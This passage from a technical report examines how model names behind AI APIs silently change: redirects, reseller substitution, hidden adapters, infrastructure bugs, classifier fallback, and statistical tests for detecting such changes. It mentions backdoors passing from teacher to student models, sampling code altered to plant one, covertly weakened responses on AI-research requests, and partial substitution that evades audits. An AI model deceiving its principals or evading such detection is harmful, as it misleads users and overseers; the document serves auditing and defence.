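The companies discussed so far redirected a name to replace a model, but a dishonest reseller may do so for extra profit. At the September prices in IT Home's report, a reseller who charged for V4 Pro but forwarded requests to V4.1 Flash would keep an extra 9.5 yuan per million output tokens. The reseller's software also writes the response the customer receives, so it can put "deepseek-v4-pro" in the model name field. Researchers have begun to audit resellers and gateways (services like OpenRouter) for this kind of substitution, in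 *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) and *GateScope*.

If a reseller serves a cheaper model under the name of the one the customer paid for, the dataset's records name the wrong model. When someone finds a fault in the named model, the producer throws away data that it never generated. If the fault is in the cheaper model, nobody has a reason to check the dataset. Anthropic's promise about model IDs and OpenAI's changelog don't help, because they describe only what happens on the developer's own service. A reseller may also substitute the cheaper model for only some requests, when demand is high or a customer seems unlikely to notice, and then even the producer's request times would not show which model generated which data.

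A lineage record should therefore name both the model and the company that served it. "V4 Pro from a discount reseller" deserves much less trust than "V4 Pro from DeepSeek".

### Why providers move names

Every model in service takes up scarce hardware, even one that few customers still use. When Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to previous users in September 2026, it said it needed the capacity for existing work and new applications. DeepSeek said it moved to V4.1 Flash because it could serve more users at lower cost. A server keeps intermediate results in memory for each conversation, and the new model's results take up a quarter as much of the fastest memory as its predecessor's.

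Providers also want customers to get fixes. Google's May 2025 preview was meant to reduce errors in function calling, the feature that lets a model request an action from other software. Most developers would want such a fix, but many would never get it if they had to change a model name first.

The third reason is that a redirect keeps programs running. If Google had switched off "gemini-3.5-flash" in October, every application that used the name would have failed that day. For a company with a customer-service chatbot, an answer from a slightly different model is far better than an error message. DeepSeek cited compatibility when it routed "deepseek-v4-flash" to the new model.

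A data producer would often prefer an error to a redirect. An error stops the run, so the producer has to choose a new teacher and may record which one. A redirect lets the run continue with a second teacher under the first one's name. Participants in the Gemini thread raised a similar objection. They accepted that Google would improve its models, but thought a dated model name should either lead to the model from that date or stop working.

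Providers could satisfy both groups more often than they do. OpenAI did so in January 2026 by moving the short names and keeping the dated ones. This ties up hardware for as long as the old snapshot stays available, which is presumably why providers don't usually do it. Google's restriction on the 2.5 models is a compromise that needs less hardware, since existing users keep the model they asked for and new users don't add to the load. Providers could also return an error when a request explicitly forbids a redirect, which would take almost no resources.

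The table sorts the main cases by what a producer could have found out at the time.

| Name and date of the move | Did the provider announce it? | Did the old version stay available? | Could a careful user have known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "chat-latest", six dates in 2026 | Yes, in the changelog | The changelog gives no name for it | That a new snapshot had arrived, but not which one |
| "gpt-4o-mini-transcribe", January 13, 2026 | Yes, with both dated names | Yes, under its dated name | Yes |
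| "gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25", May 6, 2025 | Yes, in one sentence of a blog post and in the changelog | For a while, under an experimental name and on Vertex AI | Yes, also from the model version in the response |
| "gemini-3-pro-preview", March 9, 2026 | Shutdown eleven days ahead, redirect on the day | No | Yes, from the changelog |
| "gemini-3.5-flash" and "gemini-3.7-flash", October 8, 2026 | Yes, on the day | Not on the Gemini API | Yes, from the changelog |
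| "deepseek-v4-flash", September 10, 2026 | Yes, on the day | Not on DeepSeek's API, but the July weights are public | Yes, from the changelog |
| "deepseek-v4-pro", planned for September 14, 2026 | Yes, then withdrawn | Yes, the move never happened | Yes, but one official page still states the old plan |
| Any name, at a dishonest reseller | No | Yes, from the developer, while it still serves the model | Not from the name or the response |

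## What else can alter the output while the model name stays fixed?

A provider can change a model's outputs without assigning its name to a different model. In April 2024, some users complained that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch. Anthropic's Jason Clinton replied that all of the company's servers loaded the same unchanging file and ran exactly the same software, adding, "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen" (quoted in Willison, 2024). But Anthropic now tells customers that if a model starts to behave unexpectedly under a stable ID, the most likely cause is an update to the infrastructure around the weights.

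### System prompts and adapters

The system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's text, is the easiest layer to change, and changing it doesn't require new weights. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) lists three incidents in 2025 in which Grok ran on the social network X with a modified system prompt because of rogue employees or bad updates. Such a change can still affect a student model, because the teachers' preferences in van der Weijden and colleagues' number experiment came from system prompts alone.

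A more ordinary instruction can also affect the output. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming agent, that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final responses to 100. Anthropic had seen no harm in weeks of internal testing, but it then ran a broader set of evaluations, and Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both did 3% worse on one of them. It removed the line on April 20.

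Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes two other changes from the same spring. From March 4 to April 7, Claude Code used a lower default setting for how long the model reasons. From March 26 to April 10, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from any session that had once been idle for more than an hour. None of the three changes affected the API. Coding sessions recorded in Claude Code that spring could therefore contain Opus 4.6 output from several configurations, while data generated through the API under the same model name would not.

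Adapters are small sets of extra weights, such as those that LoRA trains. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it announced that it would make the model less effective on requests for help with frontier AI development, such as building pretraining pipelines. The original system card (the document in which a developer describes a model's testing and safeguards), quoted by Willison (2026), listed the methods as "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". Steering vectors are directions added to a model's internal activations, and parameter-efficient fine-tuning includes LoRA. Anthropic would not tell users or switch them to another model.

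Anthropic dropped the secrecy within two days. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation. Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so making it robust takes time, whereas it could target an invisible one more narrowly and release it sooner. The company said it had made the wrong tradeoff and apologised.

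Anthropic expected the hidden safeguards to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to a passage thezvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. But a producer collecting examples of pretraining code would have been requesting exactly the kind of text affected. The response would presumably still have named Fable 5, and a hash of the main weights would have been the same with or without the adapter. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* concludes that companies should take guarantees about how they run a model as seriously as their published rules for how it should behave.

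### Precision, code and hardware

In a September 2025 postmortem, Anthropic explained how three infrastructure bugs had made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September. The company runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and tries to give users the same quality on all three.

One of the bugs involved numerical precision. To avoid nonsensical answers, the sampling code keeps only the most likely next tokens, usually those that together make up 99% or 99.9% of the probability. Anthropic's models calculated the probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler for Google's chips converted some operations to 32 bits for speed. Operations that should have given the same most likely token sometimes gave different results, and the token was dropped. Anthropic noticed this in December 2024 and added a workaround.

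In late August 2025 Anthropic rewrote the sampling code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a second bug. A fast, approximate routine for finding the most likely tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes. Batch size is the number of requests a chip processes together, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and thought it had probably affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

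Another bug, a misconfiguration, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong in the answer. Some replies to English questions included Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The bug affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from August 25 to 28, and Sonnet 4 until September 2. A producer could find many of these examples with a simple filter.

The third bug sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a longer context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. It began on August 5 and at first affected 0.8% of requests. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests across servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. Once a request had gone to the wrong kind of server, later requests in the same conversation were likely to go there too.

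Request times are less useful here than they were for the sycophantic GPT-4o. Even in the worst hour, 84% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the right servers, so a producer who discards that hour's data loses mostly good data. Knowing which platform served a request narrows the search much more, since misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

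Anthropic's published dates also differ slightly. *Model output quality* (2025), its incident report from the time, lists the Haiku 3.5 bug as lasting until September 5, but according to the postmortem, the company reversed the change on September 4. A cautious producer would use the later date.

The repair also changed the sampling, though the model IDs stayed the same. Anthropic switched to an exact routine for finding the most likely tokens and warned that this could slightly change which tokens near the probability threshold were included.

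On February 3, 2026, OpenAI optimised its software so that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex ran about 40% faster, and stated that the models and their weights were unchanged. In the Hacker News discussion *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex are now 40% faster*, one commenter suspected that OpenAI had made the models reason less. Another, tedsanders, replied on OpenAI's behalf that each token took less time and that the models were not writing fewer tokens. There is no sign that the speed-up made the answers worse, but unchanged weights don't guarantee that faster code produces exactly the same numbers.

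The image bug in GPT-6 Sol, which also affected the smaller GPT-6 Luna, was in the step that converts a picture into input the model can process. Text-only data from those three days should be unaffected. OpenAI advised customers to retry any image work that the bug might have affected. In March 2026, eight days after releasing GPT-5.4, it had fixed a smaller image-encoder bug in that model and told customers they didn't need to do anything. An image encoder usually has its own learned weights, and OpenAI did not say in either case whether it had changed them. It is therefore unclear whether "gpt-6-sol" pointed to exactly the same checkpoint before and after September 25.

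Hosts of open-weight models can also reduce precision on purpose by serving rounded weights that cost less to run. According to the Chinese-language outlet 商傳媒's *AI模型名實不符引關注 恐衝擊服務合約及法律證據* (2026), OpenRouter allows this unless customers opt out.

### Safety filters and fallback

A safety filter can stop an answer or cut it short. When GPT-6 Astra works as an agent, for instance, OpenAI runs checks that can stop a conversation for review. With Claude Fable 5, a filter can also cause a different model to write the answer.

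Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic at first offered only to a small number of vetted partners. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5 differs by having additional classifiers, automated systems that flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and attempts to distil the model. When Fable 5 came out, flagged requests could fall back to Opus 4.8. Where a request came from determines whether it falls back and how the user learns of it. The table combines Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* with its developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*.

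| Where the user sent the request | What happens if a classifier flags it | How the user can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's apps or Claude Code | An Opus model answers, unless the user has turned switching off | A notice, and a label with the name of the model that answered |
| The API, with default settings | No model answers | The response has the stop reason "refusal" |
| The API, with fallback turned on | A fallback model answers within the same call | The response names the model that answered and lists every attempt |

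An API customer who stores the whole response can see which model answered, but storing only part of it can lose that information. After a fallback, the API keeps a record for about an hour of which model took over, and can send later requests in that conversation straight to that model. Those responses lack the marker that normally shows where one model handed over to another, because no model declined the request. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) warns developers that statistics based on the requested model will be wrong whenever a fallback model answers.

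A single answer can come from two models. If a classifier interrupts an answer while the API is streaming it, the fallback model continues from the unfinished text. The first message of the stream has already listed the model as Fable 5, so software that saves the model name from that message will attribute the whole answer to Fable 5, although Opus generated the end.

Suppose a producer asked Fable 5 for 50,000 answers about science and programming in June 2026, with fallback turned on, and labelled the whole dataset "claude-fable-5". Opus 4.8 would have written many of the answers about virology and software exploits, and Fable 5 would have written most of the others. If someone later found a backdoor in Opus 4.8, request times would not separate its answers from Fable's, because the two models often answered within the same minute. The affected examples would also be concentrated in two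 subjects where a hidden fault could do a lot of damage.

Sorting the examples by subject afterwards would be only a rough remedy, because Anthropic made the classifiers deliberately broad. They also flag harmless questions, and they check files and search results as well as the user's own words. Anthropic updated the biology classifier on August 6, 2026, first on its own services and later on other companies' clouds. Flagged biology requests now go to Opus 5, while those about offensive cybersecurity still go to Opus 4.8. A dataset built over the whole summer could therefore contain outputs from three models under one model name.

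According to an early Anthropic figure reported by Tech Jack Solutions, fewer than 5% of sessions involve a fallback. That average is a poor guide for a specialised dataset. Anthropic tells users to expect frequent fallbacks in cybersecurity and advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology research.

When Fable 5 came out, the API didn't support fallback for batch jobs, which process many prompts at a discount and so suit large datasets. Flagged prompts in a batch came back as refusals, and the producer had to leave them out or send them to another model separately. Requests for the model's written-out reasoning, a popular kind of training data, can also be refused, and Anthropic recommends no fallback model for those.

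*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that even professional testers couldn't readily tell which model they were getting under the Fable 5 name. Inspect, an evaluation tool from the British government's AI Security Institute, does record which model produced each answer.

### Identical requests, different answers

The same model can give two different answers to the same prompt. At ordinary settings, the software picks tokens partly at random, so a different answer is not evidence of a second model. At temperature zero, it always takes the most likely token, so the answers should match, but they often differ even when the provider has changed nothing.

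The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. With three significant digits,

$$(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100, \qquad 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 101$$

In the first sum, each 0.4 is rounded away. In the second, the two 0.4s are added first to make 0.8, so the total rounds up to 101.

The wording of an answer can depend on how many other people are using the model at the same time. The server processes requests from several customers in one batch, and the size of the batch can change how the chip splits up the long sums it computes for each token, which changes how the results are rounded. "Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference" (He and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) identifies this as the main reason answers vary at temperature zero.

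Such tiny differences matter only when two tokens are almost equally likely, so that the model may choose one on the first run and the other on the second. Each later token depends on the ones before it, so the two answers can end up quite different. To find prompts with this kind of near-tie, Chauvin and colleagues sent random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and kept those that produced more than one first token. They tested 131 endpoints, covering 78 models, and found such prompts easily on most of them.

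Different text is therefore weak evidence of a different model. Identical results, like the match Gemini users found on Vertex AI, can be more informative. The mismatch those users found between the March and May previews would have proved little if it had appeared on only one prompt.

Harmless variation can also hide a real fault. Anthropic's faulty sampling routine caused errors only at some batch sizes, so a user who saw one bad answer and then a good one could not tell whether the cause was a fault or ordinary variation.

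### Which layers belong to the teacher's identity?

Only exact reproduction requires a record of every layer, down to the batch size. For tracing a compromise, a layer counts as part of the teacher's identity if changing it could give the teacher a trait, a backdoor or a serious fault that a student might learn.

| Layer | Part of the identity when tracing a compromise? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The model that answered | Yes | Another model has other weights, and may have other faults |
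| The provider's system prompt | Yes | A prompt alone can give a teacher a trait that reaches the student |
| Adapters and steering vectors | Yes | They change behaviour while the main weights stay the same |
| Rounded weights | Yes, as a separate version | Rounding changes the weights, and a fault in the original may or may not survive it |
| Image encoder | Yes, for data made from images | A fault in it can spoil every caption |
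| Sampling code, compiler and chips | Only if they have a serious fault | Ordinary updates cause small differences |
| Safety filters | No, if the record names the model that wrote each part of an answer | They affect which model answers and which examples are missing |
| Batch size and order of additions | No | They decide near-ties but don't give the model a new trait |

The entry for sampling code is the most debatable because it assumes that faults in this layer are accidents, as they were at Anthropic. An attacker who controlled the sampling code could replace tokens whenever a certain phrase appeared in the prompt, and the resulting data would carry a backdoor even though the weights were clean. A producer who worries mainly about insiders at the provider or an untrustworthy host should therefore treat the sampling code as part of the teacher.

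## How can outsiders tell that a model behind an API has changed, and how often does it happen?

Outsiders can only send requests to an API and study the answers, and the most obvious ways to do this work badly. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked several open-weight models who they were. The models named their family and developer, but questions about their size or the precision of their weights succeeded less than 5% of the time. A system prompt telling a model that it was Llama usually changed even the name it gave.

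Comparing answers word for word also fails. The same researchers put 100 questions to models through several APIs and on their own machines, always taking the most likely token, and the answers never matched exactly. Identical requests can get different answers even when the provider has changed nothing. A useful method therefore has to measure this ordinary variation first, then look for larger differences.

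### Comparing two sets of answers

Suppose a producer sends the same prompts to an API in June and again in September. Let $P$ be the distribution of answers in June, meaning the probability of each possible answer to each prompt, and let $Q$ be the distribution in September. The producer sees only samples from $P$ and $Q$, and has to decide whether those samples are compatible with $P = Q$. Statisticians call this a two-sample test. It can give a false alarm or miss a real change. The power of a test is its probability of detecting a real change.

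*How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) was an early comparison of this kind. It tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on several tasks and found large differences. But OpenAI openly offered these as different versions, so the results were not evidence of a change behind a fixed name. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), the study also reported how often one version disagreed with itself when asked again, which was 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. This baseline is still useful because if a model contradicts itself on 7% of questions, a 5% disagreement between its June and September answers is not evidence that it changed.

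Running whole benchmarks repeatedly is also expensive. The DailyBench project tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because the tests cost $5 a day.

### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed a cheaper test that works on any text and needs no answer key. It counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token:

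$$k(y, y') = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\{y_i = y'_i\}$$

Here $y$ and $y'$ are the two answers and $L$ is their maximum length. The test then compares the average agreement within each set of answers with the average agreement between the sets:

$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}_{P,P}[k] + \mathbb{E}_{Q,Q}[k] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{P,Q}[k]$$

MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. For example, the old model might answer "yes" to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time and the new model 60%. Two answers from the old model agree with probability 0.82, two from the new model with probability 0.52, and one from each with probability 0.58. The distance is $0.82 + 0.52 - 2 \times 0.58 = 0.18$. If the models were the same, it would be zero.

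With real samples the estimate is never exactly zero, so the tester needs to know how large it can get by chance. One way to find out is to mix the two sets of answers, split them at random into two new sets, and compute the distance again. After repeating this many times, the tester can see whether the original distance is unusually large compared with the shuffled ones.

Gao and her colleagues asked models to continue 25 fragments from Wikipedia, with answers of up to 50 tokens. With ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% for detecting rounded weights and watermarks (hidden statistical patterns that mark a text as machine-made). It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples. The Wikipedia prompts worked even when those examples were computer code, so a tester doesn't have to guess what a provider trained the model to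 do.

Small changes are harder to detect. Many APIs return plain text rather than tokens, so the tester has to compare characters. When comparing characters, the test always caught a Llama model rounded to four bits, but caught one rounded to eight bits only 7% of the time.

The researchers then tested 31 endpoints in the summer of 2024, where an endpoint means one model as served by one company. Each was advertised as one of four Llama models, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had published, and some differed as much as a different model would. A dataset labelled with an open-weight model's name may therefore have come from something measurably different from the public checkpoint. The audits don't show how often endpoints change, because they compared each endpoint with Meta's weights rather than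 with its own earlier answers.

### Log probability tracking

A single sampled token reveals very little about the probabilities behind it. Some APIs also return the log probabilities of the most likely candidates, usually five to 20, which are much more informative. Chauvin and colleagues built a test that sends the letter "x", requests one token, and uses these log probabilities instead of the token itself.

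The log probabilities still fluctuate. When the researchers sent "x" to GPT-4.1 for two weeks in August 2025, the value for each candidate token moved around an average. They therefore collect $N$ responses at each of two times and average the log probability of each token. If a token is missing from one response, they give it the lowest value in that response, because its true value can't be higher. The test statistic is the average gap between the two sets of averages:

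$$S = \frac{1}{n_{\text{tok}}} \sum_{i=1}^{n_{\text{tok}}} \left| \bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)} \right|$$

where $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the averages for token $i$ at the two times and $n_{\text{tok}}$ is the number of different tokens seen.

To see how large $S$ can get by chance, the tester again uses shuffling, repeatedly pooling the $2N$ responses, splitting them at random into two groups of $N$, and recomputing $S$. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which $S$ is at least as large as the original. With three responses on each side there are only 20 possible splits, and each has a mirror image with the same $S$, so the p-value can't fall below 0.1. Ten responses on each side allow 184,756 splits, which is plenty.

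To measure how small a change the test can detect, Chauvin and colleagues created a benchmark called TinyChange. They took five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and made 58 variants of each. They made some variants by ordinary or LoRA fine-tuning for 1 to 512 steps, with one example per step. For others, they deleted a fraction of the weights or added random noise. The fine-tuning examples were real conversations with GPT-4, which resemble what such models already write, so training on them changes the models little.

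The table compares log probability tracking with two alternatives. AUC measures how well a method separates changed models from unchanged ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The cost covers sending each prompt once an hour for a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Method | Prompts | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | The letter "x", one token of output | 0.915 | $0.14 |
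| Benchmark questions | 100 multiple-choice questions on algebra | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 25 prompts, 50 tokens of output each | 0.670 | $146 |

The confidence intervals of the first two methods overlap, so the difference in their overall accuracy may be due to chance. The price difference is not due to chance, and log probability tracking was clearly better at detecting the smallest changes. It reliably detected the removal of one weight in 1,024, while the benchmark questions worked reliably only when about one in 16 was removed, and Model Equality Testing only when about half were.

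A single letter works because fine-tuning and rounding usually alter nearly all of a model's weights, which shifts almost every output slightly. A tester should therefore be able to notice that someone had retrained a model to add a backdoor, even without knowing the trigger. This is an inference from other kinds of training, because TinyChange contains no backdoored models.

### Four months of hourly requests

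Because the test costs so little, Chauvin and colleagues could run it on a large scale. In 2025 they sent "x" every hour to 189 endpoints at ten companies for more than four months and collected over 1.7 million responses. Not every endpoint was available the whole time, and the observations total 42.8 endpoint-years (one endpoint-year is one endpoint watched for a year).

Every hour, they compared the latest 24 responses with the 24 before them. They counted a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. They chose such a strict rule because some endpoints were noisy and they had no list of true changes to check against.

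They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

| Company | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint-year | Endpoints | Endpoint-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 11 | 0.8 | 71 | 13.0 |
| Fireworks | 9 | 2.2 | 14 | 4.1 |
| Nebius | 7 | 0.9 | 36 | 8.2 |
| Lambda | 6 | 1.9 | 18 | 3.2 |
| Azure | 2 | 1.3 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 1.0 | 4 | 1.1 |
| xAI | 1 | 0.4 | 14 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 19 | 6.9 |
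| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 37 | 0.86 | 189 | 42.8 |

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, but most of the endpoints served such models, so comparing rates is fairer. Azure, xAI and OpenAI together had three changes in 11.3 endpoint-years, or about one every four years per endpoint. The other seven companies had 34 in 31.5 endpoint-years, or slightly more than one a year per endpoint. Public weights therefore gave users of these hosts no extra stability. If anything, the hosts changed what they served more often than the developers of closed models did.

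The lack of detected changes at OpenAI is reassuring for producers who use its API, but it covers only 6.9 endpoint-years. If each endpoint changed at random about once every 2.3 years, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing no changes in that time. The strict rule could also have missed small updates.

The researchers asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. None of them disputed that something had changed, but none confirmed what.

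Some of the 37 changes probably don't matter for tracing a compromised teacher. On one Chutes endpoint, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change to the tokenizer. Two others were duplicates, because the free and paid versions of the same endpoint changed together. The count is best read as a measure of how often any noticeable change occurs, whether to the weights or to the software and hardware around them.

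### Tokens that are nearly tied

Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter returned log probabilities. For the rest, they developed a second method, B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), which needs only the first token of an answer. A border input is a prompt for which two or more tokens are tied as the most likely first token.

Suppose the two leading candidates are A and B. The model gives each a score, and A's score is higher by $d$. At temperature $\tau$, ignoring all other tokens, the model picks A with probability

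$$p_A = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/\tau}}$$

If the scores are tied, $d$ is zero and the model picks each token half the time at any temperature. Suppose an update raises A's score by 0.01. At temperature 1, the probability of A rises from 50% to 50.25%, and a tester would need more than 100,000 samples to detect the change reliably. At temperature 0.001, it rises from 50% to 99.995%, so a few samples are enough.

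Without a tie, a low temperature has the opposite effect. If A was ahead by a full point before the update, the model always answered A at temperature 0.001 and will keep doing so.

Chauvin and colleagues proved this contrast for any number of tokens. With two, their signal-to-noise ratio simplifies to

$$\text{SNR}^2 = \frac{p_A(1 - p_A)\, g^2}{\tau^2}$$

where $g$ is the rate at which the gap between the scores changes as the weights move. In a tie, $p_A(1-p_A)$ is one quarter, so the ratio grows without limit as $\tau$ approaches zero. Otherwise $p_A(1-p_A)$ shrinks exponentially, much faster than $1/\tau^2$ grows, and the signal disappears.

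Rounding makes ties common enough that the researchers found at least one border input on 102 of the 131 endpoints they searched. A border input on one endpoint was much more likely to be one on another when both served the same model than when they served different ones, as one would expect if the ties depend on the exact weights.

### One false alarm in four

In its simplest form, B3IT compares the set of tokens that a border input produced at the beginning with the set it produces later. If either set contains a token that the other lacks, the test reports a change. Suppose $k$ tokens are equally likely and nothing has changed. With $n_1$ samples at the beginning and $n_2$ later, the probability of a false alarm is at most

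$$k\left[\left(\frac{k-1}{k}\right)^{n_1} + \left(\frac{k-1}{k}\right)^{n_2}\right]$$

Chauvin and colleagues took 50 samples at the beginning and three at each later check. For two tied tokens, the first power is practically zero, and the bound comes to

$$2 \times \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^3 = 0.25$$

This is the chance that three tosses of a fair coin all land on the same side, so checking one border input with three samples would give a false alarm up to a quarter of the time. Misses are much rarer. If an update breaks the tie so that only A remains, the simple test misses the change only if all 50 original samples were also A, which has a probability of $2^{-50}$.

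Taking more samples at each check would reduce the false alarms. Spending the same money on more prompts works better, provided the tester combines the results sensibly. With five border inputs, reporting a change whenever any one of them failed would raise a false alarm 76% of the time, since $1 - 0.75^5 \approx 0.76$.

In their experiments, the researchers instead measured how far the token frequencies had moved for each prompt and averaged the results over five prompts. They used the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the frequencies. Take a prompt that was split evenly between A and B at the beginning. If the three new samples are all A, the distance is 0.5. If they are two of one and one of the other, it is only about 0.17. When nothing has changed, the average over five such prompts is typically about 0.25, and it reaches 0.5 only if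 all five come out unanimous. The probability of that is

$$\left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^5 = \frac{1}{1024} \approx 0.001$$

If an update breaks all five ties, the average is always 0.5. Real ties are seldom exactly even, so these figures are approximate. Averaging also helps with uneven ties. If a prompt originally gave A 80% of the time, three A's in a row are unsurprising, and they add only 0.2 to the total being averaged, rather than the 0.5 an even tie would add.

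On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing reached 0.61 at the same cost, even when adapted to temperature zero. The $2.20 covers an hourly check of 15 requests, while the $0.14 for log probability tracking covers one request an hour, so B3IT and log probability tracking cost about the same per request.

### Eight changes in 23 days

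Chauvin and colleagues then ran B3IT once a day for 23 days on 53 endpoints, for a total of 1,219 checks. About one of these should reach 0.5 by chance, so they counted a change only if the average had stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four. Eight endpoints met this condition.

One of the eight was Together AI's redirect of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. The company had announced it in its changelog, so this is one of the few detections that anybody can check against a known event. Two more involved DeepSeek-V3-0324, at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected that model to DeepSeek-V3.1 in the same month, and the researchers suggest that the other two hosts may have made a similar swap, though neither had said so.

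Eight changes in 3.3 endpoint-years would be 2.4 a year, nearly three times the rate from the hourly study. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because with only eight events the true rate could be anywhere from about one to five a year, and the studies covered different endpoints under different rules. A producer who uses third-party hosts can probably expect each endpoint to change noticeably about once or twice a year. Such a change is unlikely during a week of data generation but probable during a year-long project.

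There is much less evidence about how often closed models change under fixed names. Abraham and Bucknall's scorecard measures what providers disclose about changes, not how often changes occur. The remaining evidence is mostly individual cases in which researchers repeated an experiment and got a different result.

*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) attributes a change in its results to a silent update of "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", the dated snapshot it used to evaluate the behaviour of AI agents. In eight runs in May 2026, a coefficient linking the evaluator's preferences to the agents' behaviour averaged 1.18. In eight runs in June, it was exactly zero every time. The paper concludes that a silent update is the only plausible explanation. The difference is far too large to be chance, but exact zeros in every run could also come from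 a fault elsewhere in the experiment, such as software that could no longer read the evaluator's answers. An independent test of the endpoint from the same weeks might have settled the matter. Log probability tracking had found no change in this snapshot between June and December 2025.

A second case comes from *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), which measured how a model's moral judgments depend on the wording of a question. Between June and August 2026, under the same pinned model ID, one component of the bias halved while another did not change. A single overall score could have hidden this. The model's use of written-out reasoning also changed. In June it reasoned before 59% of its answers, but in the configuration the researchers later used to recover the reasoning, it reasoned before all of them. The study attributes the shift to the serving layer and warns that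 "pinned weights are not pinned behavior", though the researchers, like most outsiders, could not confirm that the weights had stayed the same.

Changes are expected behind an alias that the provider openly points to new model versions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a test of ChatGPT-5 through such an alias, in which the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed after two months.

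### Looking too often

A 5% false-alarm rate may be acceptable for a single test of an API, but someone who monitors the API by running that test every hour should expect about 438 false alarms a year.

*Who Drifted* (2026) measured how often repeated testing raises false alarms on streams of scores from automated evaluations. It applied a standard test at the 5% level after every new observation, without correcting for the repetition. The test reported a change in 75% of the streams from one dataset and 67% of those from another, although nothing had changed in any of them. On streams that did change, some of the apparent detections were also false alarms, because they came before the change.

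*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats the problem as online change-point detection, an older branch of statistics in which a monitor has to balance false alarms against delay. The 12-standard-deviation rule in the hourly study and the four-day rule in the daily one reduce false alarms, but they delay detection and are more likely to miss small changes. Other tests keep their false-alarm rate no matter how often one checks, and *Who Drifted* found that one such test worked well on its streams.

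Delay is the lesser problem for a producer. An alarm that arrives four days late can still show roughly when the model changed, so the producer can separate the examples generated before the change from those generated after.

### When only some requests change

All of these methods work best when every request goes to the new version. Anthropic's Sonnet 4 misrouting affected 16% of requests in its worst hour, so a monitor that sent one request during that hour would most likely have seen nothing unusual.

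Averaging doesn't solve this. If 16% of responses come from a second configuration, the average log probability moves by only 16% of the difference between the two. To exceed the hourly study's threshold of 1.0, the two configurations would have to differ by more than six points on average, so one would give a typical token over 500 times the probability that the other does. Two servers running the same model would rarely differ that much.

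Dishonest resellers can exploit the same weakness by replacing a small share of the answers with another model's. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a quantized Llama model into answers from the original. When 20% of the answers came from the quantized model, Model Equality Testing flagged the mixture no more often than it would have flagged the original by mistake.

Detection is harder still because honest hosts choose their own temperatures, default system prompts and repetition penalties, often without documenting them. *API-TAIL* (2026) sets its thresholds high enough to tolerate these choices. With those thresholds, an adapted version of Model Equality Testing never detected a 10% substitution in 200 requests.

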